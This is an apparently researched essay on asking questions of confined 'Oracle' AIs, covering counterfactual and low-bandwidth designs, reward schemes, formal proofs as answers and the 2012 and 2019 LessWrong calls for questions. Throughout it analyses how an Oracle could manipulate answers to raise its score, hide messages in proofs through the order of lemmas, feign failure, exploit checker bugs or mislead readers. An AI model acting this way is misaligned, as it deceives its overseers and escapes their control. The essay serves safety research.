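Suppose a city asks a counterfactual Oracle whether to build a flood barrier. After an erasure, a person answers the question instead and may ask the Oracle about anything else, such as how fast the sea is rising or what the barrier would cost. The same rules apply to these subquestions, so an erasure may lead to another person and more subquestions. An automatic system, such as a language model, compares the person's final answer with the Oracle's hidden one. If M(Q) is the Oracle's answer to question Q, H(Q | M) is the answer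 of a person who can consult the Oracle, and d measures the difference between them, the Oracle's penalty is

L = d(H(Q | M), M(Q))

Dai asked whether the Oracle might answer a subquestion in a way that made the main answer easier to predict. For example, it could exaggerate the cost of the barrier so that the person would almost certainly say "no". Christiano replied that an Oracle that cared only about the current question would have no reason to do this. If it also cared about other questions, there would be a problem even when people asked questions one after another, because it could use its first answer to get people to ask an easier second question.

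Dai thought the nested arrangement was still worse. When questions are asked one after another, manipulation can change which questions the Oracle gets, but it doesn't improve the Oracle's score on any particular question. When they are nested, the answers to subquestions change the person's answer to the main question, so manipulation can improve the Oracle's score on the main question. Christiano found it hard to see why this difference mattered and preferred to ask what kind of Oracle training would select. Dai's point seems right for an Oracle whose goal is to score well on a fixed set of questions, since it could make all of them easier without changing which ones people ask.

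Hubinger considered giving a reward only if all the subquestions were erased too. Nobody would then read any of the Oracle's answers, but people would have to do all the work themselves. With three subquestions for every question and five levels below the main one, they would have to answer 364 questions. Dai pointed out that they might as well think about the main question for a while and write down their thoughts for the Oracle to predict. Hubinger agreed that this was a good point.

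Hubinger next suggested subtracting from each penalty the average error on the other erased questions in the same tree. If the errors on three questions are 3, 1 and 2, the penalties become 1.5, −1.5 and 0. The penalties always add up to zero, so copies of the Oracle can't all gain by making one another's questions easier. But the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the Oracle's answer to the question being scored. Hubinger noticed that the usual training method, which adjusts a network according to how its answer changes its penalty, would therefore make the same adjustments with or without the subtraction.

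Another participant found that the Oracle could get a perfect score by answering every question with the same text, a convincing argument that the reader should give this text as the answer. When the person asks a subquestion, the Oracle supplies the argument, and the person copies it out as the answer to the main question. This exactly matches the Oracle's hidden answer, which is the same text.

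## What makes a question safe to ask

When the Future of Humanity Institute asked LessWrong's readers for safe questions in 2012, Wei Dai objected to the request itself. In *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, he argued that an Oracle and its users form a single system, and that the danger depends on at least six things:

- the Oracle's design
- its utility function, which is the formal statement of what it tries to achieve
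- the background knowledge its operators give it
- the methods of containment
- the questions
- what people do with the answers

These affect one another, so a question that is safe in one system can be unsafe in another. Dai thought the institute was in effect asking people to design an entire safe Oracle system.

The grain merchant's question supports him, because the same question gets different answers in different setups. An ordinary Oracle that the whole grain trade listens to answers "no", while a counterfactual Oracle answers "yes". The ordinary Oracle would also answer "yes" if its only reader were a merchant who bought a few sacks, or if its background knowledge covered the weather but not the behaviour of traders.

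After choosing a design, the operators still have to decide what to ask. One participant in the thread suggested assuming that the box works and that the Oracle may be dishonest, then looking for questions that people could still ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke start from much the same assumptions.

### Five tests

With either of their designs, a question is reasonably safe and useful if it passes five tests:

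1. The operators can list every permitted answer in advance, or they can settle the Oracle's reward without anyone reading the answer.
2. A person or a program can work out the reward by the end of the episode.
3. Reading the answer does not change which answer is right.
4. A true answer would not be dangerous in itself.
5. The users have decided before asking what they will do in response to each answer.

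A fixed list of answers limits what the Oracle can say, and a reward that does not depend on its readers removes its incentive to influence them. An open question such as "How should we run this hospital?" lacks both protections if the hospital's director reads the answer and then grades it.

Scoring an answer can take effort. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking a counterfactual Oracle whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is erased and give the result to the automatic judge. If they would drop the treatment whenever the answer was erased, the Oracle would have nothing to predict. The quality of the answers people read therefore depends on how carefully they score the erased answers.

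Reading the answer creates a different problem for each design. Operators of a low-bandwidth Oracle need to ask questions that are "top answer preserving", while a counterfactual Oracle's forecast may be wrong once people have read it.

Deciding in advance how to respond to an Oracle's answer limits the Oracle's influence. Suppose a city asks how high the river will rise on Friday. It decides beforehand to evacuate the riverbank if the forecast is above five metres and otherwise to do nothing. If a program applies this rule and shows nobody the number, the answer can only determine whether the city evacuates, so the Oracle has one bit of influence over the city even if it reports the height to ten digits.

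A participant in the 2012 thread also suggested starting with questions whose answers people already know, since the Oracle could not tell a test from a real request. This would catch an Oracle that is often wrong, but not one that manipulates people with accurate answers. A very capable Oracle might also guess which questions its operators could not have answered.

Another participant worried that the Oracle might misread a question's grammar, and that no question would be safe until someone had verified how it interprets language. Both designs largely avoid this problem because the reward defines the question. The wheat Oracle earns its reward for predicting the price, however it interprets the merchant's sentence. The operators must instead make sure the reward matches what they want to know.

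### "Which AI safety project is best?"

Suppose a foundation has proposals from 1,000 AI safety projects and wants to know which is best. The question fails as it stands because nobody has said how to score an answer. If the foundation funds only the project the Oracle names, it has nothing to compare the results with. In *Contest*, Armstrong proposes comparing the Oracle's choice with a project drawn at random.

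In the low-bandwidth version, the foundation gives the Oracle the list of 1,000 projects, so its answer needs only about 10 bits. The Oracle names project A. The foundation draws project B at random from the other 999 and gives both the same amount of money for a year. Judges then compare the results. The Oracle gets a reward of 1 if they think A did better and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends.

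If the Oracle estimates that project 412 has a 90 per cent chance of beating a random rival, and that every other project has a lower chance, it names 412 because that gives the highest expected reward, 0.9.

The foundation must choose between a reliable project and a promising gamble. Suppose most projects produce results worth 1. One project is certain to produce results worth 2, while another has a 5 per cent chance of producing results worth 1,000 and is otherwise worthless. If the Oracle earns a fixed reward for beating B, it names the reliable project, which almost always wins. Armstrong and O'Rourke would base the reward on how much A outperforms B. The gamble then has an expected margin of 50 − 1 = 49, against 2 − 1 = 1 for the reliable project, so the Oracle names the gamble.

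The foundation also has to stop the announcement from deciding the winner. If people know which project the Oracle chose, good researchers may join it and the judges may expect more of it. Almost any project the Oracle named might then win. The foundation can reduce this effect by announcing both projects together without saying which was drawn at random.

The questioner should remove dangerous proposals from the list before asking, and commit in advance to a fixed grant for one year. Even then, the judges can reward only what they can see after a year, and the value of good research may take longer to become clear.

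In the counterfactual version, if the answer is erased, the foundation can't fund the project the Oracle named, because that would reveal the answer and let it influence the world. Armstrong therefore has the foundation commit instead to drawing both projects at random in that case, funding them for a year and comparing them. The question is which project the Oracle predicts will beat the others most consistently.

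An automatic system can score the answer by checking whether the first project drawn is the one the Oracle named. If it is, the Oracle earns 1 if that project wins and 0 if it loses. If it isn't, the Oracle earns 0. With 1,000 projects and erasures in 1 per cent of episodes, the chance that the comparison tests the Oracle's answer is

0.01 × 1/1,000 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. The expected reward for naming project 412 is 0.00001 × 0.9 = 0.000009. Every other project's chance of winning is multiplied by the same small number, so 412 is still the best answer.

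A foundation that asked such a question every working day would wait about 400 years, on average, for a reward that depended on the answer. By then it would have had about 1,000 answers erased and given grants to about 2,000 randomly chosen projects. In Armstrong's example, with a million projects, the chance that any one question leads to such a reward is one in 100 million.

Because the expected reward is so small, a deceptive answer is worthwhile for the Oracle if it has about a 1 in 110,000 chance of persuading someone to break the rules. The foundation should therefore ask only for the name of a project, not for the Oracle's reasons.

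The scoring wastes far fewer erasures if the Oracle gives a number for every project, its estimate of the chance that the project would beat a random rival. After an erasure, the automatic system scores the number for the first project drawn. If q is that number and I is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a score of 2Iq − q² gives the Oracle its highest expected reward when q is its honest estimate. Every erasure then produces a useful score, so the Oracle receives one in about 1% of episodes. If there are no ties, the average chance of winning is one half, so the expected reward for honest estimates is at least 0.0025, nearly 300 times as much as before.

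One *Contest* participant turned Armstrong's example into a general method. A counterfactual Oracle chooses an answer from a short list, and if its choice is erased, people test an answer drawn at random from the list. The participant set the reward to minus infinity if the Oracle's choice differs from the tested answer. That would make every choice equally bad, but a reward of zero works. The participant wanted to question several such Oracles in turn, for example about how to build a better processor, and stop at the first erasure. With erasures in 1 per cent of episodes, the chance of receiving 20 answers in a row is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. People would rarely have to test an answer, but in the processor example each test would require building a processor.

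### The NP genie

Some answers can be checked without a year of work or a panel of judges. In *The NP genie*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a genie that can answer only by pointing people to ordinary evidence. Once they know where to look, the evidence must be clear to every competent person who examines it, so nobody has to trust the genie. The name comes from NP, a class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer, even if that evidence is very hard to find. For example, finding a route through 50 cities that is shorter than 1,000 miles may take a long time, but adding up the distances on a proposed route takes only a moment.

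The genie may use at most 1,000 characters of plain English. Aaronson would ask it for the location of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, or for a sketch that experts could complete into a solution to a famous mathematical problem. If the genie gave a false location for the aircraft, people would waste a search and learn that it had misled them.

Aaronson considers silence informative too, because it means that no such evidence exists. That inference works for a genie that always answers when it can, but an Oracle might be silent because it failed to find the evidence or because it preferred people not to have it.

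Checking an answer can also be harder than it looks. Aaronson had included the location of the Ark of the Covenant among his questions, and a commenter, Ernest Davis, asked how anyone could verify that a find really was the Ark. Davis also suggested asking for counterexamples to mathematical conjectures, including the Collatz conjecture. It says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Aaronson replied that a counterexample might take an extremely long time to verify. If the numbers kept growing, calculation alone could not show that they would never reach 1.

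Another commenter, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, thought the weak point was the people doing the checking. If they ask for a plan they will expect to stop climate change, they may get one that only sounds good. They could then ask for an argument that would convince them the plan is bad, much as Cohen and colleagues proposed for BoMAI. Stephens-Davidowitz still suspected that an adversarial oracle was far more likely to lead to dystopia than utopia.

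An answer can also be easy to check but still dangerous. In the same comments, Drake Thomas proposed asking for the passwords to other people's email accounts, or for a short text that would convince a particular person to do a particular thing. Anyone can check a password by typing it in. Checking protects the user from false answers, but it doesn't prevent the harm that a correct answer can do to other people.

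### Formal proofs as answers

Mathematics has an advantage here, as Aaronson pointed out. Once people have expanded the genie's sketch into a full proof, they can check it mechanically. In a *formal proof*, every step is written in a precise language, so a program can check that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The program can be fairly simple even if finding the proof requires great intelligence.

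Several participants in *Contest* wanted to ask for formal proofs. One asked the counterfactual Oracle to prove an important theorem, perhaps one of the Millennium Prize problems, with a penalty of 1 if the checker rejected the proof and 0 if it accepted it. Another offered a reward of 1 for a correct proof, 0 for no answer and minus infinity for an incorrect proof. An Oracle with any doubt about its proof or the checker would never answer under that rule. If the penalty for an incorrect proof were 999 instead, the Oracle would answer whenever it was more than 99.9 per cent sure.

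Proofs hardly need the counterfactual design, because their correctness doesn't depend on who reads them. The checker can test every proof immediately, and the operators can then finalise the reward and shut the Oracle down before reading the proof. The Oracle therefore gets feedback on every answer and gains nothing by influencing readers.

A correct proof can still contain a hidden message. Armstrong said he could easily write such a proof himself by adding extra steps and lemmas, which are smaller results that help to prove the main one. He was replying to a participant who had assumed that a valid proof in a formal language could not hide a message. Even a proof with no extra material can hide one in the order of its lemmas. Twenty lemmas that don't depend on one another can appear in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, enough to convey 61 bits.

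An Oracle that cares only about its reward has no reason to hide a message, because the checker has already determined the reward. The danger comes from an Oracle that acquired some other goal in training, and neither the checker nor the score would reveal that goal.

Gurkenglas suggested asking for the *shortest* proof. The Oracle would also have to prove to the checker that no shorter one exists, and people would never see this second proof. The Oracle would then have no room to add extra lemmas to the proof people do see. Another participant proposed using a fixed ordering, such as alphabetical order, to choose between equally short proofs.

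The second proof may be much harder to find than the first. It has to rule out every shorter string of symbols, and for a proof 1,000 bits long there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. An Oracle might find a clever argument that covers them all, but a manageable one may not exist. A participant suggested running several Oracles and taking the shortest proof they found, which is more practical but would not show that the proof was the shortest possible.

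Christiano had described another way to get the shortest proof nine years earlier. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (paulfchristiano, 2010), he imagined asking an untrusted AI whether it could find a proof of length 1. The AI would give any proof to a filter, which would tell people only whether it had received a valid one. They would then ask a new AI about length 2, and so on until one succeeded. Next, they would ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, then 00, and so on, until they knew every digit.

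If the shortest proof has 10 million digits, this takes about 20 million questions, and *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* admits that the method is very inefficient. An AI can't falsely claim success, because the filter checks the proof, but it can pretend to have failed, which would direct the search towards a different proof. The method therefore works only if each AI has a good enough reason to report a proof whenever it can find one.

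*Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* proposes that nobody read the proof. Its theorem-proving oracle looks for a proof or a disproof, the checker tests it, and people learn only whether the theorem is true, false or undecided. The operators shut the oracle down if it gives up more than 1 per cent of the time, so it can rarely withhold an answer for its own purposes. Leaving the proof unread keeps the hidden messages from reaching people, but they also miss any new ideas in it, and each run of a superhuman system gives them about one bit of information.

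A question can be unsafe when people need to use the answer itself. An oracle asked for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that it sorts correctly, could supply one that sorts perfectly and also starts a nuclear war. To prevent this, *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* suggests translating each question into a puzzle about matching two networks and shuffling the labels, so that the oracle can't tell what its answer is for.

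An oracle that recognised a familiar pattern could reverse the shuffling, a weakness acknowledged in the proposal. The puzzle also requires matching every point in one network with a point in another, and nobody has shown that all problems with easily checked answers can be translated into that form. Finding a copy of a small network inside a larger one would be a better choice, because all of those problems can be translated into it.

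### Machine-written proofs in 2026

AI systems have quickly become able to produce formal proofs of new research results. In September 2025, Aaronson said that AI could help an expert who was stuck on a proof, but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper that was correct and good (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented attempts at ten research-level problems, which the company said were hard to verify without expert review.

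OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. An internal version of the company's Astra model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a language for formal proofs. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in computing. Willison (2026) took this to be the cost per problem, and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

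The success of these models makes it more plausible that a theorem-proving Oracle would be useful. Answers that people can check by machine now include new results in coding theory, group theory and lattice cryptography. But these models were not confined Oracles, so their success is little evidence of whether confinement or the reward schemes would work.

The checker confirms only that a proof establishes a given formal statement. Someone still has to make sure the statement matches what people wanted to ask. Suppose the operators request a sorting program and define success as "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this definition, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The operators also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* notes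 that experts still have to validate the translation from the informal argument into code, and to judge how new and relevant a result is.

The checker may also have bugs. The *Contest* participant who asked for proofs of Millennium Prize problems worried that the Oracle would exploit such bugs, and suggested using several different checkers. The Oracle would then need an invalid proof that every checker accepted, which should be harder unless the checkers shared a bug. If the checker runs on the Oracle's own hardware, the operators also have to protect it from tampering.

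Most readers will also want an explanation in ordinary language. A participant in the 2012 thread proposed asking for every proof in both English and a machine-checkable form. The checker can't test the English version, which could be misleading or persuasive even if the formal proof was perfect. The operators could withhold the English version and have people write their own explanation from the formal proof, but this would take a lot of slow and difficult work.

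## The public calls for questions, 2012 to 2020

On 27 January 2012, Armstrong posted *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, a three-sentence request, on LessWrong. He said that the Future of Humanity Institute wanted readers' ideas, and that they could interpret the question as narrowly or broadly as they liked. He offered no prize, set no deadline, and didn't say what kind of Oracle he had in mind or what its goal would be.

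### Suggestions from 2012

The request drew 41 comments, but fewer than half proposed a question. One participant listed several, including how to write a friendly AI, what the top risks to humanity were, and how people could make the Oracle safer to operate. The list applied only if people could trust the answers and had already stopped the AI from "covering the world with question-askers", as it might do if it wanted to answer as many questions as possible.

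Others tried to make the Oracle behave well through the wording of their questions. One suggested asking the Oracle whether it was afraid of being in a simulation run by a more powerful, human-friendly AI that was testing whether the Oracle deserved to survive. Another proposed starting each question with "Responding as an AI friendly to mankind would". A hostile Oracle that wanted people's trust would presumably give a friendly-sounding answer in both cases.

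Another idea was to ask the Oracle which questions the user should put to it, with "should" defined by the user's own values. Someone pointed out that the Oracle could reply that the user should ask that same question. The next version asked for the answer to the best question, and the imagined reply was "42". Both jokes illustrate that the Oracle can satisfy the wording of such a request without telling anyone anything useful.

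The most elaborate proposal was a set of questions for the Oracle to work on in parallel. The first was "What is 1+1?" and the others were whether it would need more than a millisecond, a watt, a cubic foot of space or 10²⁷ atoms to answer any of them. The user would ask only which question it would answer first. If it named the one about atoms, it had probably misunderstood what people wanted from the sum, and the user could stop there. But the Oracle might have to start work on all the questions to find out which came first, so the test could cause the disaster it was meant to detect. The proposer, who had already called the approach a bizarre way to write safety measures, accepted this point.

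### Why readers disputed the question

Wei Dai's complaint that a question's safety depends on the whole system was one of several objections to the request. A participant called FAWS didn't see why it mattered whether an Oracle could be safe. FAWS argued that if the main danger is that somebody eventually builds a hostile AI, one harmless Oracle does nothing to prevent it. FAWS saw the point of asking how to stop such an AI, but a question that would "only save a few million lives" seemed unimportant by comparison. Dai agreed, and thought using an Oracle to reduce the risk of human extinction was a very different problem from finding safe questions.

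Others were unsure what an Oracle was. One participant asked Armstrong for a definition. Another wrote an imaginary conversation in which the first speaker defines an Oracle as a machine whose goal is to answer accurately, then worries that it may have hidden goals and give inaccurate answers. The second speaker asks in what sense they have an Oracle at all. The confusion was reasonable, because the word can refer either to a machine's goal or to its confinement. Only the first definition assumes that the machine is honest, so a machine called an Oracle because it is confined may still lie.

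Others thought almost nothing was safe to ask without explicit limits on the Oracle's resources. One would have allowed only questions that people were sure needed a manageable amount of computing. Another thought it "almost certainly correct" that no question was safe, because the Oracle would use every resource it could get to keep answering forever.

The call produced very few useful questions, and nobody stated a question together with a way to score the answer. The objections helped more, because they showed what a better call would have to specify, starting with the Oracle's objective and when it has to stop.

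### The rules of the 2019 contest

Armstrong called for questions again in the summer of 2019, this time with prizes and for two specific Oracle designs. *Contest* offered $350 for the best question to ask a counterfactual Oracle and $350 for the best question to ask a low-bandwidth one. Armstrong would distribute another $300 as he saw fit among entries that didn't win, mainly for innovative ideas that did not quite work. He also promised "exceptional rewards" to anyone who opened up a new category of useful questions.

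Each entry had to be a separate comment, begin with the word "Submission" and name the design it was for. People could enter as often as they liked, revise their entries if they labelled the changes, and comment on other people's entries. The contest stayed open until 31 August had ended everywhere in the world. Armstrong advised entrants to describe the physical setup, what the Oracle was trying to maximise, and what people would do if they didn't see the answer.

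He also wrote three sample entries, which he recommended for their format, not their quality. In the first, a counterfactual Oracle predicts Google's share price a month ahead. After an erasure, its penalty is the squared difference between its prediction and the real price, and the programmers don't ask any Oracle the question for the rest of the month. The stated purpose was to show the company's true value and remove some of the noise from the stock market.

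A later edit to the post required entrants to state the episode's length and how to calculate the result. It also allowed only one run of the Oracle per episode, and entrants generally could not use other Oracles on the same problem unless they explained why this would work. Armstrong confirmed to William_S, one of the eventual winners, that entrants could ask a series of questions if they waited for each result before asking the next.

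Armstrong left open what entrants should assume about the Oracle and its surroundings. Dai asked whether they should assume that training reliably produced an Oracle with the intended objective, how capable the Oracle was, and whether other AIs were nearly as capable. Dai explained that this mattered because each design had only one prize, which Armstrong probably wouldn't give to an entry whose assumptions he found very unlikely. Armstrong replied that entrants could assume either that training was reliable or that it wasn't. He said the ideal entry would have huge benefits and complete safety under minimal assumptions, but he expected a trade-off and couldn't tell in advance which kind of entry would be most useful.

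This didn't satisfy everyone. In *problems with counterfactual oracles*, a discussion held while the contest was open, one person was unsure whether the Oracle was just "souped-up modern ML", meaning an improved version of the machine learning of the time. The other had asked Armstrong and felt he had not really given a useful answer. How good an entry is depends on how capable the Oracle is assumed to be. Asking for a future scientific paper is pointless if the Oracle is too weak to predict one, and may be dangerous if it is clever enough to hide something in the text.

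### Who entered, and what went wrong

The 46 comments that participants offered as submissions contained about 75 separate questions. Dai wrote 11 of them, six for the counterfactual Oracle and five for the low-bandwidth one.

Six of the 46 submissions, and two suggestions that nobody had labelled as submissions, drew replies that they lacked a list of possible answers, a way of scoring answers or a defined episode. Others may have had the same faults without anyone correcting them in public. One of the six was a list of 12 questions for the low-bandwidth Oracle, including which global risk people were neglecting, whether AI would kill everyone, and how to win the prize. The reply was that this design could not take any of them without a list of possible answers, and that the counterfactual Oracle might be able to take some after changes, but that they would be highly dangerous if its answers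 were unrestricted.

Another entry asked for the most likely solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of aliens. The question did have a short list of possible answers, such as that planets like Earth are rare. But the entrant expected a lie to be exposed only gradually, as new observations failed to fit it, and the Oracle needs its reward by the end of the episode. Somebody else proposed asking "What is good?" and learned that people would already need a definition of "good" to score the answer. Someone also revived the 2012 idea of asking the Oracle what to ask, and an objector asked how anyone would reward a counterfactual Oracle for a list of questions that nobody had seen.

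In *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs*, Armstrong (2019) complained that some entrants clearly hadn't understood how the Oracles worked. He told them that every question needed an automated way to check the answer. This rule is right for a counterfactual Oracle but too strict for a low-bandwidth one, whose answer people can judge. Armstrong's own sample question about which friend would surprise him most broke the rule, since he was going to decide the result himself.

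Some of the trouble probably came from the explanation, not the entrants. *Contest* described each design in two sentences and linked to longer accounts. One newcomer asked whether either Oracle could explain how to work out coffee's importance to the American economy. Another participant summed up both designs in a sentence and suggested that an expert could write an essay about coffee after an erasure. The counterfactual Oracle could be rewarded for predicting that essay, though its version would only be as good as the expert's. The newcomer said this made much more sense.

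### The awards

Armstrong announced the winners on 17 June 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, and apologised for having been very slow. More than nine months had passed since the deadline. He divided the $1,000 among seven people:

| Winner | Award | Reason |
|---|---:|---|
| Wei Dai | $350 | best questions for a counterfactual Oracle |
| Wei Dai and William_S | $350, jointly | predicting crime (Dai) and criticising plans (William_S), with a low-bandwidth Oracle |
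| cousin_it | $150 | finding that messages can travel back through Oracles whose prediction periods overlap |
| evhub (Evan Hubinger) | $50 | using Oracles for iterated amplification |
| Paul Christiano | $50 | a useful critique of Hubinger's idea |
| Gurkenglas | $25 | using Oracles to see how predictable history was |
| romeostevensit | $25 | a very thorough outline of issues around Oracles |

Dai's first prize was for "any one of" several posts, so no single question won it. Armstrong wrote that the best ideas for the counterfactual Oracle were to automate or speed up difficult human work by having it predict what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. He found Dai's suggestions of this kind the most useful. Dai's entries about predicting the top future posts on a research forum and articles in future publications best fit this description. Armstrong also liked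 Dai's idea for using an Oracle repeatedly.

Armstrong didn't explain why the two low-bandwidth ideas were the best, or say how their authors should divide the money. If they shared it equally, Dai won $525 in total, a little over half the prize fund. He had wondered early on whether his first entry would be marked down because the idea was not very new. Armstrong didn't answer that directly but encouraged him to submit more, "since your ideas are good".

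### How well the prize worked

The contest cost only about $13 per question, and nearly all the questions named a design, which nobody had been able to do in 2012. The quality of the winning questions is much harder to judge, because Armstrong defined the problem, helped to invent both designs and chose the winners. He published no scores and did not compare entries with one another. A second judge might have disagreed with him about the balance between safety and usefulness, particularly as he had never settled how capable the Oracle was.

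The smaller awards are some evidence that Armstrong was not simply protecting his own work. The largest, $150, went to cousin_it, whose entry concluded that people shouldn't use counterfactual Oracles with long answers at all and ended with an apology to him. With the $50 for Christiano's critique, $200 of the $300 set aside for ideas that nearly worked went to people who had found or discussed flaws. Only $75 went to new uses for an Oracle, and the last $25 went to an outline of the subject that didn't propose any particular question.

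The published rules promised the $300 to entries and did not mention paying for criticism. Dai had recommended doing so in a comment on Armstrong's reminder, six days before the deadline. He wanted future contests to reserve some money for good comments, so that people would point out flaws in the entries, and mistakes in other people's criticisms, that the judge might miss. Entrants already had a reason to criticise their rivals, but people who hadn't entered had no financial reason to comment. He also thought it was unfair for someone whose critique made an important contribution to get nothing. Armstrong called this a good idea, and Christiano's award followed it.

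Dai's advice seems right, and it matters more for Oracles than for most subjects, because a clever question may look safe until somebody notices a way for the answer to affect the reward, and the question's author is badly placed to notice. An entrant's criticism of a rival is useful too, but the entrant gains if the judge believes it, whether or not it is correct. That is a good reason to pay people for answering criticisms as well. In the comments, cousin_it and another participant worked out a remedy that made cousin_it's flaw much less serious, but the results include no award for it.

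Christiano's critique also applied to the contest as a whole, because the rules encouraged people to argue from incentives, saying that an Oracle that wants reward won't manipulate anyone if manipulation earns it no reward. Christiano wanted arguments that a system with the desired property exists and that training will find it. Dai asked whether this was an objection to the setup of the contest, since Armstrong would presumably reward entries that did well when judged by incentives. Christiano replied that it was an objection to reasoning from incentives, and that it was stronger against some versions of that reasoning than others. He also thought people should specify the training method more clearly. The rules didn't require one, so an entry could meet every requirement without giving any reason to expect that training would produce the Oracle it described. Armstrong said the exchange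 had improved his understanding of both Christiano's approach and his own.

The contest was open to anyone, but much of the money went to people who already knew the field. Christiano and Hubinger were alignment researchers, and Dai had been writing about Oracles on LessWrong since the 2012 call. Perhaps they had the best ideas, but the results are only weak evidence that a public prize produces good questions that specialists would have missed.

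Participants who wanted to improve their ideas sometimes had trouble getting a response. Gurkenglas won $25 for a proposal that Armstrong said he didn't know how to make precise, but nothing for factor c, which limits how far an Oracle can favour particular answers and was precise enough for others to calculate with. When asked to develop that idea further, Gurkenglas added a fuller account, requested feedback, and then complained about having to continue without any. No prize went to sandfort, who worked out how to turn any low-bandwidth Oracle into a counterfactual one. A judge with $1,000 and no fixed date for the results could not give 46 entries much attention, and participants had a long wait of nine months to find out whether their ideas were worth pursuing.

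### Later prizes

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a much larger contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the related problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. *Open Thread 207*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described the task as finding clever ways to make an AI tell the truth in a contrived fictional scenario about a diamond theft. Prizes ranged from $5,000, five times Armstrong's whole fund, to $50,000, and successful entrants might also receive a job offer.

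Armstrong's contest required entrants to invent the question, the list of answers, the scoring and the circumstances, so no two entries dealt with quite the same problem. The Center's contest gave everyone the same scenario, which makes it easier to compare proposals and to show that one of them fails. The Center also wanted to introduce people to its ideas and see whether they were suited to alignment research, so it welcomed basic questions and requests for clarification. Such a contest can be useful even if nobody solves the problem, because the organisers learn who thinks well about it.

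*Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas*, in which the organisers of another contest offered money for suitable problems, gives some idea of how hard it is to set one. They rejected one candidate partly because entrants might get lost in details of AI capabilities and molecular biology, and partly because it allowed few impressive answers short of a full solution to the alignment problem. They preferred a problem they could explain in a few sentences or pictures. Armstrong's contest handled partial answers well, since he had set aside money for them, but the confused entries suggest that a few sentences were not enough to explain his two designs.

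None of the posts and comments that link to *Contest* announces another call for Oracle questions, and the latest of them is from March 2026. One, posted six weeks after the results, is a question about the dangers of having "GPT-N", a future version of OpenAI's language models, write a post for the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Dai's first entry had proposed almost the same task, having a counterfactual Oracle predict the forum's best posts.

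## What the contest entries asked and how they hold up

Most of the workable entries in *Contest* asked an Oracle for work that people would have done anyway, advice on where to look, a forecast of events, or the next action to take. Wei Dai entered at least one question of each kind.

### Work that people would have done anyway

Dai's first entry asks a counterfactual Oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum during some future period, such as the next six months. If there is no erasure, researchers read the predicted posts at once. If there is an erasure, they write their own posts as usual, and six months later a machine learning model compares the Oracle's stored answer with the posts that readers voted highest. The Oracle gets a higher reward for a closer match.

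The approach is attractive because it could speed up research. Suppose researchers need a month to absorb six months of predicted posts, and then ask for the next six months. If erasures occur in 1 per cent of episodes, a round takes one month 99 times out of 100 and six months otherwise, averaging 1.05 months. If the predictions were perfect, the field would move between five and six times as fast as it does now.

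The Oracle scores highest when it writes what people would have written, including their mistakes. If every researcher would overlook the same flaw for six months, the predicted posts won't mention it, even if the Oracle has detected it. Repeated rounds make better posts possible, because they show what the field would achieve with years of extra time. But if researchers build on a false result from one batch, their posts in the next period will be worse, and the Oracle will predict those worse posts.

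Posts about experiments are also difficult because the Oracle would have to predict the result before anyone had run the experiment. A post with the wrong number looks almost identical to one with the right number, so the error would reduce the Oracle's reward very little. Readers would have to run for themselves any experiment they wanted to rely on, and would lose some of the time they had saved.

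Dai recognised that the Oracle might find text that fools the comparison model, and suggested falling back on a simpler measure of similarity. Another participant asked what would happen if a different AI had written some of the posts to manipulate people. An honest Oracle would then reproduce the manipulation. Dai proposed having the Oracle predict a private forum inside a safety research team instead. This keeps strangers out, but team members might still post text that an AI had written for them.

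"Plagiarize the future", another of Dai's entries, extends the idea to any publication, such as newspapers, journals and websites. The episode ends when the real issue appears, and the scoring is the same. A predicted newspaper might report a factory fire three weeks before it happens, in time for the owner to repair the wiring. People could also use the predictions to advance research or make money. The risk of manipulation is greater than with a private forum, because anyone who can get text into the newspaper can get it into the Oracle's answer.

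One entry, which asked the Oracle to predict a vote, avoided most of these problems. A country is about to convene 100 randomly chosen citizens, who will study a proposed law for months and then vote on it. The Oracle predicts how the votes will divide, and its penalty grows with every vote it gets wrong. The entrant based the idea on Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens, which considered abortion. The answer is a few numbers, so it has little room for a hidden message, and a government could learn from it what ordinary people would think after careful study. But a government that trusted the forecast might cancel the assembly and base the law on a debate that never took place. The entrant thought the question was better suited to testing an Oracle than to making laws.

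Two entries failed because they scored the effects of the Oracle's text. One asked for a book that would increase public support for research on extending human life, and suggested a reward based on sales or opinion polls. The other asked for a nuclear arms treaty and would have counted the countries that signed it. After an erasure, nobody sees the Oracle's book or treaty, so the sales and signatures depend only on what people wrote themselves, and every answer earns the same reward. The judge would instead have to compare the Oracle's text with the human one, as in Dai's entries.

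### Where to look

Other entries use a low-bandwidth Oracle to point at something that already exists or that people have already thought of.

| Entry | What the Oracle picks | What people then do | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan criticism (William_S) | a line of thought about a plan for safe AI | spend a fixed time on it and on another drawn at random | given if they judge the Oracle's pick more useful |
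| Bug Finder (Dai) | a place in a program and a type of bug | experts search there for that bug | the seriousness of the bug they find |
| Overlooked Comment (Dai) | an existing forum comment | judges rate it among random comments without knowing which is which | the judges' average rating minus the comment's real score |
| Ranking of experiments (James Miller) | an order for a million experiments | carry out three drawn at random | given if experts put the three in the same order |

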